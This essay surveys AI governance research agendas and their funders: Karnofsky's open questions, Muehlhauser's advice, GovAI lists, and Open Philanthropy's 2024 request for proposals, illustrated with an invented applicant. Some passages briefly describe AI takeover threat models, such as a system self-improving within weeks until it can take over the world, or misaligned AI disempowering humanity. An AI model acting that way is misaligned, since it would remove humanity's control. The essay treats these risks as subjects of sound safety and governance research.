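Another strategy question is what a realistic best case would look like. Karnofsky found it daunting to describe the steps to a good outcome, even if alignment turns out to be easy and everyone at the leading companies wants what is best for the world. One difficulty is deciding who should be allowed to create digital minds, if that becomes possible, and whether the copies should vote. He wanted a plan that its supporters could announce in public and that would make rivals more willing to cooperate, which rules out taking over the world and promising to govern it well.

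The remaining strategy question, how a company or government should act when it is close to building transformative AI, gets a fuller treatment below.

Karnofsky's last three questions concern takeoff, or how quickly AI goes from modest usefulness to transforming the world. He described three possibilities:

- An AI system improves itself within weeks, or even faster, from not very capable to capable of taking over the world.
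- Something like five to ten years pass between a world much like today's and one where the economy at least doubles every year.
- People broadly accept that transformative AI is near or already here well over a decade before it is too late to change course.

Whether AI takeoff is fast or slow affects what a funder should support. If it is fast, a few developers or a single country may decide nearly everything, so it makes sense to work in advance on alignment and on the culture of the organisations likely to lead. If it is slow, there is more reason to improve institutions in general.

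He also asked which uses of AI will matter enormously before AI becomes generally capable. For example, armies and police forces might come to rely on robots, which would change who could stage a coup. Karnofsky knew of nobody working on this question, and he thought it harder to study alone than most of the others because it would require talking to people in the affected industries. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* later covered similar ground, though this doesn't prove that Karnofsky's list prompted it. It contrasts two paths to very general AI, one where it arrives in a world much like ours and one where AI has already sped up the economy and become a bigger political issue. On the first path, it says, preparing to automate safety research seems especially important, while preparations for other changes can more easily wait.

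The final question is how longtermist funders should invest their money. They might accept different risks from ordinary investors, or hold assets that gain value in situations where money would do the most good, such as shares in companies that would profit if AI advanced quickly. Karnofsky estimated that, over ten years, an extra percentage point of annual return could easily be worth over $1 billion to the major longtermist funders. He added that longtermist capital was disproportionately exposed to cryptocurrency, so some hedging might be wise. Nine months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, as did the Future Fund, a large longtermist grantmaker that depended on it, so a convincing answer by that summer could have been worth a great deal.

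### One question in detail

For each question, the appendix describes how people could apply an answer, how someone might start working on it, and who already was. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser used the name "AI deployment problem" for the question about companies and governments close to transformative AI.

Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine running an AI company. You are at least 95% confident that enlarging one of your systems, at a price you can afford, would give you a "virtual scientist" within three months that could automate research and quickly produce extremely advanced technologies. You aren't confident that you could align it, and you would need at least another year to become confident. You have little idea whether other companies are as close. You could build it and hope for the best, approach your rivals about moving cautiously, or go to your government. But you would have to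 decide what to show your rivals, and you would need to know what to ask the government for and whom to ask.

Karnofsky would start by writing down many scenarios like this one, working out the best moves in each, and looking for moves that recur. He had already done some of this and ended up with a simple flowchart. He noticed that preventing the theft of a trained AI system seemed extremely hard and extremely important in a broad range of scenarios, which helped prompt a post encouraging people to consider careers in information security. This is a small example of what he meant by actionable, because a short exercise gave people something to do without requiring a complete theory.

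He expected more work of this kind to suggest other actions, such as ways for companies and governments to coordinate for specific purposes, and policies for deciding when research is too dangerous to publish or sell. Funders could then encourage those actions.

People had proposed particular measures, such as a "windfall clause" committing AI companies to share extreme profits. But Karnofsky knew of no plausible proposal for what a company should generally try to do if it was close to transformative AI. He knew of at most a handful of people who aimed to produce such a proposal within about a year.

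Allan Dafoe, the director of GovAI, had already used almost the same predicament to introduce the field in *AI Governance* (2018). He imagined a leading company that expects that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months, and asked which deployment plans would be most likely to benefit the world. Three and a half years later, Karnofsky found no plausible answer to the question, even though it had appeared in the field's founding agenda.

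### Who could do the work

Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people at organisations worked full-time on questions like these. He left out people working on their own because he found their number harder to judge. He also applied a strict standard. Many academics study ethics, for example, but he guessed that fewer than 10 were thinking about it in ways likely to directly inform his question about long-run outcomes. Some of the people he named, including Davidson and Carlsmith, worked for Open Philanthropy, so the funder employed a noticeable share of the small field it wanted to enlarge.

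He believed that very few people could do this work, but that inexperience wasn't the main obstacle, and he worried that some of the few were ruling themselves out. He suggested that they find out in stages:

1. Read a question and imagine having a free day to work on it. If you can't picture what you would do, stop.
2. Read enough background to begin thinking and writing about the question, without trying to master the subject.
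3. Free up a day and see whether you do at least two hours of focused work and end it a little further along. If another couple of tries go no better, stop.
4. Find four weeks and see whether you do about 60 hours of focused work, which is three hours a day, five days a week.
5. Spend several months on a rough draft that argues for at least one useful point.

Karnofsky expected most people to stop at one of the first three stages, none of which requires leaving a job. When a reader asked whether it would help to have worked in government or a similar institution, he replied that some experience or contact with insiders was important, but several years of it probably weren't necessary.

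Karnofsky was also looking for an unusual temperament. His model was Nate Soares, who gave up a ten-year quest to reform how governments work so that he could donate to, and later work for, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies alignment. Karnofsky wanted people who could have built a whole worldview of their own but would choose to work on these questions because they thought it would do more good. He was trying to persuade people to change topic rather than pay them to, although people moving from a free day to four free weeks would often need money too.

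### Who took the questions up

80,000 Hours soon recommended the questions to its readers, saying they seemed particularly high-impact and encouraging anyone who might be suited to one to explore it. It didn't add them to its own lists by discipline, because many crossed disciplines and differed from what most academic departments do. This mismatch would be an obstacle for a doctoral student, who has to satisfy a department.

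Attempts at answers were rarer. Caleb Parikh, who was thinking about grant programmes for this kind of research, commented under Karnofsky's list that he hadn't met many people who had put substantial effort into the questions, though he had seen many who supported others trying. About 40 posts and comments link to the list, including newsletters, career advice and work on nuclear risk, but judging by their titles, only a few try to answer one of the questions. Someone who tried for a day and stopped would leave no public record, so there may have been many more attempts than this suggests, but there can't have been many finished answers.

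Evan Murphy made one of the most explicit attempts to answer a question from Karnofsky's list. In *New series of posts answering one of Holden's "Important, actionable research questions"* (2022), he announced that he had spent a couple of months on the question about well-defined alignment research. Karnofsky had asked for research that was relevant to the hardest and most important parts of the problem and that new researchers could join without adopting an unusual worldview. Murphy planned to test interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, against both conditions. He warned that he would answer only part of the question because he wouldn't compare interpretability thoroughly with other kinds of research.

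His series, *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century*, consists of an introduction and an analysis of seven scenarios in which interpretability might help solve alignment. It doesn't include the planned post on whether new researchers could easily join the field. A funder considering fellowships or a grant programme would have needed it, because funding can't bring many people into a field that is hard to enter.

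The list influenced Murphy's choice of question, but he was already entering the field and began the series as the final project of a course on AI safety. He did not draw Open Philanthropy's attention to interpretability either, since the funder had already issued a call for proposals on it, which Murphy mentioned.

Karnofsky later worked on his own questions. He found it hard to recommend actions for a development that might be decades away, so in August 2022 he proposed "nearcasting", or answering strategic questions as if transformative AI would arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky 2022), he applied this method to companies close to transformative AI. He imagined a company, Magma, that could develop transformative AI within a year, and an organisation, IAIA, that tracks such projects and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA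 could be anything from a private non-profit to an agency created by treaty.

At first, Magma has no powerful system that it knows to be safe. It should work on alignment, protect its models from theft, make deals with other developers to reduce the pressure to race, and produce things that benefit everyone. IAIA should monitor projects and encourage good safety practices. Both have to be careful about what they share, because information about avoiding dangerous AI often overlaps with information about building powerful AI. Once Magma has powerful systems that it trusts, Magma and IAIA should use them to reduce the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe. If that looks likely to fail, IAIA might recommend that governments suppress dangerous projects, even by cyberattack or a credible threat of military force. Even after misaligned AI is no longer a major worry, people might still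 use advanced technology to seize power.

This was more specific than the earlier discussions Karnofsky knew of, but he simplified the problem to be that specific. The company in his February example had little idea how close its rivals were, whereas Magma can delay for at least six months without worrying that a competitor will release a similar, less safe system. Karnofsky also assumed that Magma and IAIA are both competent, well-meaning and aware of each other's good intentions. He didn't rank most of the actions because their importance would depend on the details. His answer would be much less useful to a company that didn't know the size of its lead and distrusted its rival.

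Two other researchers extended the Magma scenario and added numerical estimates. One gave the company a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56%. They also estimated how much the risk would change if people doubled their efforts to reduce it, and their best guesses were 3% and 0.4% of the existing risk. These are guesses about an imaginary company, but they show how much two people could disagree while accepting the same scenario.

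### Large questions or narrow studies

Many researchers who shared Karnofsky's aims preferred what he called "bite-sized chunks", such as a historical case study, a clarification of terms or a report on one narrow question. He thought this was reasonable, especially for practice. But he argued that people who tackle the large question directly learn to skip details that won't change the answer, a skill he considered one of the most important in this work.

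Karnofsky added that an imperfect answer to a large question shows other people which narrow studies would be useful. His example was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, partly by comparing the computing power needed to train it with that of the brain. He acknowledged that the report handles many smaller questions imperfectly or badly, but pointed out that many of them later became the subject of other reports and debates. This is good evidence that a large, flawed report can prompt further research, though not that its forecast was right.

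Two months later, Muehlhauser (2022) argued more strongly for the direct approach. *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* advised researchers to tackle the big question and give a numerical answer, even though it would be unjustified in many ways and would need revising later. Muehlhauser had come to think that one-off papers of fewer than 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, because they can't be thorough enough to persuade people or to support later work. He learned more from projects that often took one to five years of full-time work. Open Philanthropy's reports on when transformative AI might arrive totaled about 1,185 pages.

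His examples don't entirely support the rule. One of the investigations he cited as a model, Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, is about 90 pages long. His clearest example of research that led to policy proposals, Saif Khan's work on the semiconductor supply chain and the policy options it created, began with a series of narrower papers. After five papers, Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether Khan was making real strategic progress. By about the eighth, two years in, he could see that Khan had investigated most of the key premises and possible objections and had made a fairly robust case for a particular set of policies.

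A sceptical reader commented that research normally works the way Khan's had. Khan had put out small pieces that other people could criticise, then used what he learned to write something longer. The reader asked why anyone should write a single enormous report instead. Muehlhauser agreed that progress could be incremental, but said it almost never came from different authors building on each other's short papers. A single author or team carries over context and unwritten knowledge from each paper to the next.

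Muehlhauser gave no count of attempts, so his "almost never" is only an experienced reader's impression. But if he is right, keeping a team together matters more than the size of each question, which affects how a funder should pay for the work. A funder that reviewed Khan's work after the fifth paper would have had little proof that it was worth continuing. Funding each paper separately, with different authors, would have been even less likely to produce what Khan eventually did.

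Long reports can change what a funder does. Muehlhauser's report on consciousness, about 485 pages long, helped Open Philanthropy decide to expand its animal welfare grants to help fish. In AI governance, the direct approach produced less in the short run. A year after his advice on worldview investigations, Muehlhauser still offered his twelve policy ideas for the United States only as tentative guesses. Nearcasting may be one way to combine the approaches, since Karnofsky kept the whole question but fixed enough assumptions to make it manageable.

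Muehlhauser wanted researchers who would focus on work relevant to decisions and who weren't too attached to the academic expectation of following whatever currently interested them. Researchers who accept those terms give up some of their choice of topic to whoever is making the decisions, often a funder in this field.

### How other lists choose their questions

Karnofsky chose the questions he thought most important and actionable, and worded them so that an answer would be a recommendation or close to one. Other authors have written lists that are less demanding for the reader.

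| | Author's tie to a funder | Intended reader | A typical item | Help offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, 2018 | Directed GovAI, which Open Philanthropy and others funded | Researchers new to the field | What conditions could start an international AI race? | None, but he invited comments |
| Anderljung and Carlier (2021), in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* | Collected the ideas at GovAI | Junior researchers | Nuclear safety in China | Possible mentors, advice and collaborators |
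| Karnofsky, 2022 | Co-founded Open Philanthropy | People able to tackle very broad questions | How much does it matter which country develops transformative AI first? | Possible support or prizes later |

Dafoe deliberately gave little advice about what to study first, because he thought a vast range of work needed doing and people should specialise according to their interests, insights and comparative advantage. He grouped the questions under the technical landscape (what AI may be able to do and when), AI politics (how companies, governments and the public will deal with it) and ideal governance (what institutions we would create if we could). He warned readers that the result could feel like a "firehose". A political scientist could study what starts an AI race with ordinary academic methods and leave others to decide what follows from the findings, but a researcher answering Karnofsky's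 question about which country should lead has to decide that as well.

Dafoe still wrote partly for funders, since he addressed the agenda to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme risks. He gave particular thanks to a group that included Karnofsky and Muehlhauser. In his *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, he also thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for their funding. These funders were more varied than a reader might expect, since the Leverhulme Trust has no special commitment to AI risk.

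Anderljung and Carlier did not claim that their ideas were top priorities, and each idea represented only the view of the person who wrote it. A student could explore some in a few months, while others could fill a doctorate. Many read like titles of papers, such as "Bubbles, Winters, and AI" or a history of past fears about nanotechnology. Several concern computing power. A student could finish most of these projects without having to decide whether AI development should go faster or slower. That makes the list much easier to use than Karnofsky's, but it also makes the answers less likely to help a funder decide what to do.

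The compilers asked people to get in touch even if they planned to work alone, so that GovAI could help them avoid duplicating each other's work. Aird replied that he would like to know later how many people had responded and how much good work had resulted. Such figures would be useful for every list discussed here. At least one idea did reach another list. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a page of topics for students, includes GovAI's suggestion to study whether governments should set up funds for computing power and how to design them.

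Later lists kept the broad scope but changed the subjects. *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, compiled by Anderljung and von Knebel at GovAI, contains 78 questions, including how concentrated the AI market will become, who will capture the economic value that AI creates, and whether activist shareholders could influence its development. The 2021 ideas drew heavily on comparisons with nuclear weapons, biology and nanotechnology, but by 2024 the AI industry was large enough to study directly.

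In January 2024, Lukas Finnveden, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, published a series of ideas for people looking for projects that would help transformative AI go well by means other than alignment. The series covered governance during explosive technological growth, AI's effects on what people know and believe, the rights of digital minds, and what could still help if alignment failed. Most of the projects would be useful even if alignment were certain to succeed. In 2022, a reader of Karnofsky's list had suggested adding a related question about how good the future will be if transformative AI is aligned. If it won't be very good, solving alignment is not enough, and a funder should spend more on institutions and cooperation.

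People who compile these lists also borrow from one another. In *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson focused on the questions that seemed most important to Barnard, but often drew on other people's lists to get closer to a consensus. 80,000 Hours compiled its questions mainly from existing collections, including those by Dafoe and Aird. Its staff often chose questions that better illustrated a discipline over ones that seemed more important. They suggested that researchers in both business and global priorities study a practical problem for funders from Muehlhauser's 2017 list: how donors should coordinate when each would prefer the other to pay for a project.

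This borrowing makes it hard to judge how much agreement there is. If the same question appears on five lists, five people may have independently decided that it matters, or four may have copied it from the first. A student who consults several lists could easily take copied questions as evidence of a consensus.

By 2026, some authors were asking questions about the people who fund the research instead of about AI. For example, Austin Chen, a co-founder of the grantmaking charity Manifund, wrote questions about AI safety grantmaking. Grantmakers are among the people best placed to answer such questions, and they can act on the answers without waiting for anyone else to release money.

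## How a request for proposals selects and reshapes projects

A researcher who takes a question from a published list has to find the time and money to answer it. With a request for proposals, the funder offers money and chooses who gets it, so its staff have several chances to influence a project before work starts. Open Philanthropy opened its AI governance call on 17 July 2024, when staff member Julian Hazell posted *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One reader suggested that he define "RFP", so the format was apparently new to some of the people he hoped would apply.

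Staff at Coefficient Giving hoped to keep the call open indefinitely. The organization closed it on 25 January 2026, after about 18 months, to give staff more time to look for gaps themselves.

### Six subjects and one condition

The call asked for work on six subjects:

| Subject | What staff wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Technical tools that make rules workable, and technical answers that inform decisions | Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft |
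| Policy development | Government policies detailed enough to debate and carry out | A licence for developing frontier models |
| Frontier company policy | Practices that leading AI companies could adopt, or that governments could require | An "if-then commitment" to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability |
| International AI governance | Routes to broad agreement, and better cooperation between the most important states | A way for rivals to check that each is keeping an agreement |
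| Law | Legal frameworks and tools, and careful drafting | Liability for harm caused by AI |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | A better understanding of how transformative AI might arrive and what could go wrong | How quickly AI might go from useful to transformative |

For policy development and international governance, the call mostly links to other people's work, so the examples in those two rows are only illustrations. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* gives a better idea of what technical AI governance involves. Its questions include how to enforce a particular rule on computing power in practice and how outsiders could audit a model without making it less secure. Answers to questions like these can make a policy more feasible, and so more likely to become law.

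Most people who study AI governance could fit their work somewhere in the table. The requirement that every project have major relevance to global catastrophe excluded far more of them than the table did. The call's only other exclusion was for work better suited to one of Open Philanthropy's other open calls on AI.

A footnote describes the kinds of catastrophe staff had in mind. AI systems with the wrong goals might permanently disempower or kill humanity. AI might help someone develop extremely powerful biological weapons, or develop them by itself. It might also speed up technology so much that it disrupted global institutions and the balance of power between countries. The last kind is broad enough to cover much of political science, provided the author is writing about a much more powerful technology than today's.

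Staff didn't rank the six subjects in the governance call, so applicants had to work out the staff's preferences from examples. Open Philanthropy (2025) was more explicit the next year in its guide to a call for technical safety research. It described 21 research areas, put a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those for which it would set a high bar, and encouraged applicants to avoid the areas with daggers.

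### The papers that staff already liked

The call names seven papers as examples of research that such grants could fund. Three are about computing hardware: one on trends in the computing power used to train AI, one on the semiconductor supply chain, and one on building security features into chips. The other four cover tests for extreme risks, the regulation of frontier models, surprising new abilities in language models, and tort law, which governs compensation for harm.

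Staff thought no short list could cover the range of work they wanted, so they linked to a longer list of valuable research contributions and said that future work could usefully extend or challenge many of them. This list became a second, far more detailed agenda alongside the six subjects. Someone deciding between two projects on chips could look up which earlier chip studies the staff had valued and what questions those studies had left open. Muehlhauser had included a similar selection in his 2020 account of the governance grants, under the heading "Example work I've found helpful".

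Karnofsky's list of open questions described gaps where he knew of almost no work. An applicant given a list of finished papers will probably start from a valued paper and propose another on the same subject, which is easier to plan and easier for staff to judge. Research is then likely to concentrate on subjects where somebody has already done good work.

The call's advice on research proposals has a similar effect. Staff wanted a realistic scope, usually with a specific audience and perhaps a place to publish. They also wanted applicants to say which questions they hoped to answer, how firm the answers were likely to be, and which related questions they would leave out. This is sensible advice for a study of chip security, but it is much harder to follow for Karnofsky's question about how much it matters which country develops transformative AI first, because the researcher may not know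 what to leave out until well into the work.

Two years after Muehlhauser recommended long investigations over short, separate papers, his organisation issued a call that suited the short papers better. First grants usually lasted one or two years, and Muehlhauser had needed about two years to see that Saif Khan's semiconductor research was making real progress. However, the call listed strategic clarity among its aims, and staff could renew a successful grant.

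### From a one-hour form to a grant

Applicants could ask for money for research, for training or mentoring, for general support, or for other projects such as a conference or a database of AI incidents. They then went through up to three stages:

1. The applicant fills in an expression of interest, which should take no more than an hour. Staff aim to reply within three weeks, and to most people within one.
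2. If staff are interested, the applicant usually writes a full proposal, which should take two to six hours. Staff again aim to reply within three weeks.
3. If the proposal succeeds, a member of staff investigates the grant. The applicant can clarify and develop the proposal in discussion with the investigator, and they settle the budget.

The funder's staff had designed the process to save time for both sides. Applicants who already knew what they wanted to do spent only three to seven hours on forms before an investigation began. But most people whose expression of interest failed got no feedback, so they couldn't tell whether the problem was their subject, their record or their explanation of the project, and anyone who wanted to try again had to guess what the funder would prefer.

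Coefficient Giving gave six criteria in the call, and warned that they weren't a complete list:

- Theory of change, meaning a plausible account of how the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe.
- Track record, or other evidence that the applicant can do the work.
- Strategic judgment, which includes deciding well under uncertainty or time pressure, explaining one's reasoning openly and giving due weight to the size of a problem.
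- Project risks. Applicants should identify the most important ways in which the project could fail or do harm, rather than list everything that might go wrong.
- Cost-effectiveness, including costs to other people, such as the time that evaluators spend on the project.
- Scale, with a usual first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

Staff looked mainly at theory of change, track record and strategic judgment in the expression of interest, and examined all six criteria in the full proposal. An applicant therefore had about an hour to connect her work to preventing a catastrophe and to show good judgment as the funder understood it. The call doesn't explain "reasoning transparency" or "scope sensitive", phrases used in effective altruism. A professor of administrative law could have both qualities without knowing that she should show them.

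The criterion on risks requires applicants to address some of the uncertainty that troubled Muehlhauser in 2020 about whether an intervention would help or harm. An applicant who wants to develop a policy has to consider how it might backfire before she gets funding to study it.

The funder favoured applicants with established positions in several ways. For research, staff generally preferred people working at or closely with a think tank, academic lab or similar institution, because the institution could help them plan the work and spread the results. Independent researchers could still apply, as could people without a record of good research if their project was especially promising and well defined. Staff discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, and they held requests for general support to a higher standard than requests for project grants.

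Applicants for general support needed a proven record, and the funder's staff expected their future plans to stay close to what had already worked. An organisation that wanted to try something different was supposed to apply for a project grant, which would tie the money to the new plan. The funder therefore let organisations control their own agendas mainly when it could predict what they would do and approved of it.

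Funders commonly have these preferences, since a think tank with good accounts and an experienced director is more likely to finish a report than a stranger working alone. High demand made the preferences matter more. On 16 October 2024, three months after the launch, staff announced that applications had overwhelmed them. They chose to raise the bar instead of closing the call, and said they would now reject some proposals they would previously have taken further. Staff short of time will probably find it easier to approve a familiar kind of project from a familiar institution, because an unusual one takes longer to assess. The call contains no evidence that this happened, but in it the funder does count the use of evaluators' time as a downside.

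Applicants rejected by Open Philanthropy could also miss out on money from other donors. With an applicant's permission, staff could share the proposal with other philanthropists they advised, who would probably give more than $50 million to this kind of work in 2024. Those donors didn't act on most of the recommendations they received, but staff said permission to share still made funding substantially more likely. Most of the donors had other advisers too, so a rejected applicant might reach them another way.

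The funder's influence continued during the investigation. In 2026, a Coefficient Giving employee who was recruiting grantmakers wrote that it funded proposals "often with some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". The employee was describing proposals that come in by any route, not only through the governance call, and didn't say how large the changes usually are. An investigator might correct a budget, introduce the applicant to someone doing similar work, or replace the main question. The investigator may also know about unpublished research that would make the original plan redundant, and the applicant would then probably welcome the change.

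### A scholar of hiring software applies

Helen Pryce, an invented colleague of the invented liability scholar Nadia Brandt, studies bias in hiring software. In this example, some places require employers to get an outside audit of the software they use to rank job applicants, and Pryce wants to know whether these audits reduce discrimination. She plans to compare audited systems with unaudited ones, interview auditors and publish the results in law journals. She needs $70,000 a year for two years, mostly to pay an assistant. She reads Open Philanthropy's call and asks what she must change to qualify.

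As it stands, her project is ineligible. A better research design wouldn't help, because even an exceptional project had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. Biased software can keep thousands of people out of work, but it is hard to see how it would kill or disempower humanity, help someone build a weapon or upset the balance of power between states.

The smallest change would be to add a paragraph arguing that society must learn to govern today's AI before it can govern more powerful systems. That may be true, but it would justify studying almost any AI product equally well. The call suggests asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. If Pryce found that audits cut discrimination by a fifth, an official trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would have no obvious reason to act differently.

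Her explanation of the result could be more useful to that official. Suppose Pryce suspects that audits fail when the software company chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides what the auditor may see. A company that develops frontier models could hire auditors on the same terms to check for dangerous abilities. She rewrites her question to ask what legal powers outside auditors need to find faults that a company would rather hide. Hiring software becomes one case study and financial accounts another, and she applies the lessons to frontier models in the last part of the project.

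This version has a good chance of qualifying. The call mentions third-party audits as an example of frontier company policy, and it invites historical case studies and comparisons with other fields. Pryce can keep her methods, contacts and much of her data. But she will no longer measure whether the software treats job applicants fairly, which was the purpose of the original study. She will also write for AI companies and the officials who regulate them, so employment lawyers may never read the results.

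Pryce could move further from her earlier work and study liability for AI disasters, as Brandt does. That would certainly be relevant, but she has published nothing on it, and staff consider an applicant's track record from the start. The project on auditors is probably the best compromise between meeting the catastrophe requirement and staying near her earlier work. She might also name an adviser who knows frontier AI well, which, according to the call, can help applicants who lack a research record.

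Her budget is another obstacle. Staff thought other funders should ideally support projects costing less than $200,000 a year, and named five, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Applicants could still bring a smaller project to Open Philanthropy if other funders had rejected it. Open Philanthropy has supported legal research on a much smaller scale. Good Ventures lists a $19,783 grant to the Touro College & University System for Professor Gabriel Weil's work on AI governance, with no mention of the call. A small grant like that would have suited Pryce better than the call's usual minimum.

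Pryce can spend several months applying elsewhere, or she can make the project bigger. She decides to add a postdoctoral researcher, a computer scientist who will test what auditors can discover with different kinds of access, and a workshop for AI companies. The budget rises to $230,000 a year. Staff will check that she can justify the cost. The additions may well improve the research, but they will take up most of her time for two years, so she will do less work on hiring software than she would have done without a grant.

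Pryce completed the expression of interest in an hour, but redesigning the project took her three weeks. The funder's time estimate assumes that applicants already have a plan they are excited about, and Pryce's plan was for a different study.

Staff invite Pryce to submit a full proposal and then assign an investigator. He likes her question about auditors but doubts that financial accounts are a good comparison, and he asks whether she could draft a model law instead of one of the planned articles. Pryce thinks the comparison is the most original part of the project. She might have refused to drop it in the first week, but she has now told two people that she may be able to hire them, so she agrees.

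If the grant goes through, the public record will probably describe it in one sentence as research on outside audits of advanced AI. Readers of that record won't know that the project began with job applicants, and Open Philanthropy's staff may not know either, because Pryce made the largest changes before they saw anything. A funder can truthfully say that it rarely asks applicants to change their subject, even though many of them changed it before applying.

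She could also have kept her original project and looked for another funder. For example, the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for Proposals* offered up to €200,000 for projects on holding people accountable for harm from AI in Europe, so a study of European employers might have qualified almost unchanged.

### How much an applicant can disagree

Open Philanthropy's staff expected many strong applicants to disagree with them, as they disagreed with one another, and the research they described left some room for this. An applicant could examine how strong the evidence is for an important claim about the risks, or argue that a current policy proposal would be unworkable or unwise. Before the call closed, staff also added a statement, absent from the version online in August 2025, that they were nonpartisan and welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum.

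Suppose Pryce thinks people exaggerate the danger of an AI catastrophe. Under the call's terms, she could propose to test the weakest part of the argument for worrying about one. She could not get money to study hiring software by arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely and discrimination is already happening. The funder was open to disagreement about the answers, but applicants who disagreed about which problem to study had to look for funding elsewhere.

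The remark that familiarity with the funder's perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances is ambiguous. It may mean only that people who understand what a funder wants write more relevant proposals, as in any grant programme. It may also mean that people who share the perspective do better. The suggested readings include *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Two of the papers on regulation and testing appear both as readings and as examples of fundable work. Judging by their titles, none of the readings is a critic's reply, so a sceptic could learn from them what the staff believed but would have to find the best objections elsewhere.

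Berger and Oehlsen write that the funder's earlier approach aimed to give grantees substantial flexibility. A funder can do this and still have a good deal of influence over who becomes a grantee. If Pryce gets her grant, she may work for two years without interference on a question she would not have chosen.

### What the call is known to have funded

Coefficient Giving appears not to have published the number of applications, the success rate or the total amount awarded through the call. However, Good Ventures' grant pages link at least three grants to a request for proposals on responsible AI governance.

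Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem* records the largest grant, $2,725,000 for the Governance of AI Lab. Noam Kolt, who leads the lab, studies AI governance and legal alignment, which draws on law to guide how AI systems behave. The grant shows that staff were willing to spend heavily on legal research when it dealt with the AI systems themselves.

In April 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, received a two-year grant of $443,732 for research led by Matt Sheehan on international AI governance and frontier AI companies. The grant is worth about $222,000 a year, close to the bottom of the usual range. According to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, it followed earlier support in March 2022, so the funder already knew Carnegie before the call.

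The third grant, listed by Good Ventures as $500,000 to the non-profit research organisation Speculative Technologies, paid for a 15-week training programme in AI safety leadership. Participants may influence later research, but the grant didn't fund an answer to any of the questions in the call.

All three fit the preference for established organisations, and the two research grants look more like selection than inducement. Kolt's grant supports a lab he already led, and Carnegie was already a grantee. But the pages describe only what the funder agreed to fund, not the first drafts, so they don't show whether Kolt or Sheehan changed anything to suit the call, or whether an investigator asked them to.

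The three grants total about $3.7 million. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reports that in April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $11,510,081 over two years in general support for the think tank of that name, and doesn't mention the call. The institute had already received support in April 2024, before the call opened. The comparison is rough because other grants may have come through the call, but it suggests that a large share of the money for AI governance went to organisations the funder already knew. In the call, Open Philanthropy told previous grantees to contact their last investigator before filling in the form.

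The rejected proposals would reveal more about the call's effect than the successful ones. They would show whether staff mostly turned down weak work on catastrophic risk or good work on other subjects, and how often people like Pryce applied without changing their projects. None of this is public. When the call closed, staff thanked the applicants and said they were excited about the projects they had funded so far.

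## Paying for a single answer: commissioned studies and prizes

Applicants to the governance call proposed their own projects, even if they did so with the funder in mind. Researchers have much less to decide when a funder writes the question and pays for the answer. Holden Karnofsky tried this in 2023, the year he took three months' leave from his role as Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive to study safety standards for AI companies. He offered to pay for case studies of standards in other industries, with money he would request from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2024), in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, described the aim as gaining general context for work on possible AI standards and regulation.

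### What Karnofsky wanted to learn

Karnofsky used "AI safety standard" to mean guidelines that would reduce the risk of harm if AI companies followed them. Under such a standard, a company might have to test whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if so, withhold the model until the company has added certain protections. He hoped that companies would promise to comply, perhaps to please their employees or pressure competitors, and would then find it embarrassing to back out. Governments might later turn the standard into law.

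The people he talked to disagreed about how to reach that goal, including whether industry associations or independent non-profits should write the standards, how expensive a standard could be before companies refused it, and how outside evaluators could stay neutral and still understand a company well enough to judge it. He also wanted to know whether voluntary standards often shape later regulation.

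He had already done one short case study himself, on farm animal welfare, based on a conversation with his colleague Lewis Bollard. He learned that the first version of a standard may matter more than later ones, because the people who revise it usually try to keep about the same number of companies participating. He also learned that a company can have reason to keep a promise that nobody audits, since a whistleblower could expose the company to a claim of fraud.

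For the paid studies, he suggested biological laboratories, nuclear power, chemicals, airlines and medicines, where the stakes are high and the standards demanding. He thought finance was promising because its risks are hard to assess, as he expected AI's to be, and he also named cybersecurity and some environmental schemes. He asked for studies of failures as well as successes, and gave the example of credit-rating agencies, whose mistakes led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk.

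Karnofsky would normally pay for up to 50 hours per study at $75 an hour or more, so a 50-hour study at the lowest rate cost $3,750. Authors didn't need to know the industry beforehand. He wanted each study to have a source for every key claim and run 10 to 50 pages, with the main points readable in one to three pages.

These terms avoided Muehlhauser's difficulty in defining projects for researchers who didn't share the funder's outlook. A researcher can find out how often a chemical plant is inspected, whatever they think of AI. Karnofsky himself decided what the findings meant for AI, which did depend on outlook.

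### What he got

Readers suggested more subjects, including the American law on health records, security rules for card payments, surgical robots, and state governments that make towns follow housing plans. One reader offered a study of the Fair Trade movement that he had already written. His study and one on card payments ended up in the collection.

Another reader raised the more basic problem that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe. A member of the committee writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act answered this, one of the harder questions about AI standards, in an unpaid comment. He said that when experts can't agree on any test for a system, standards bodies write the standard so that the system has no way to comply. The maker may then be unable to sell it in the EU, although he added that the Act offers some other routes.

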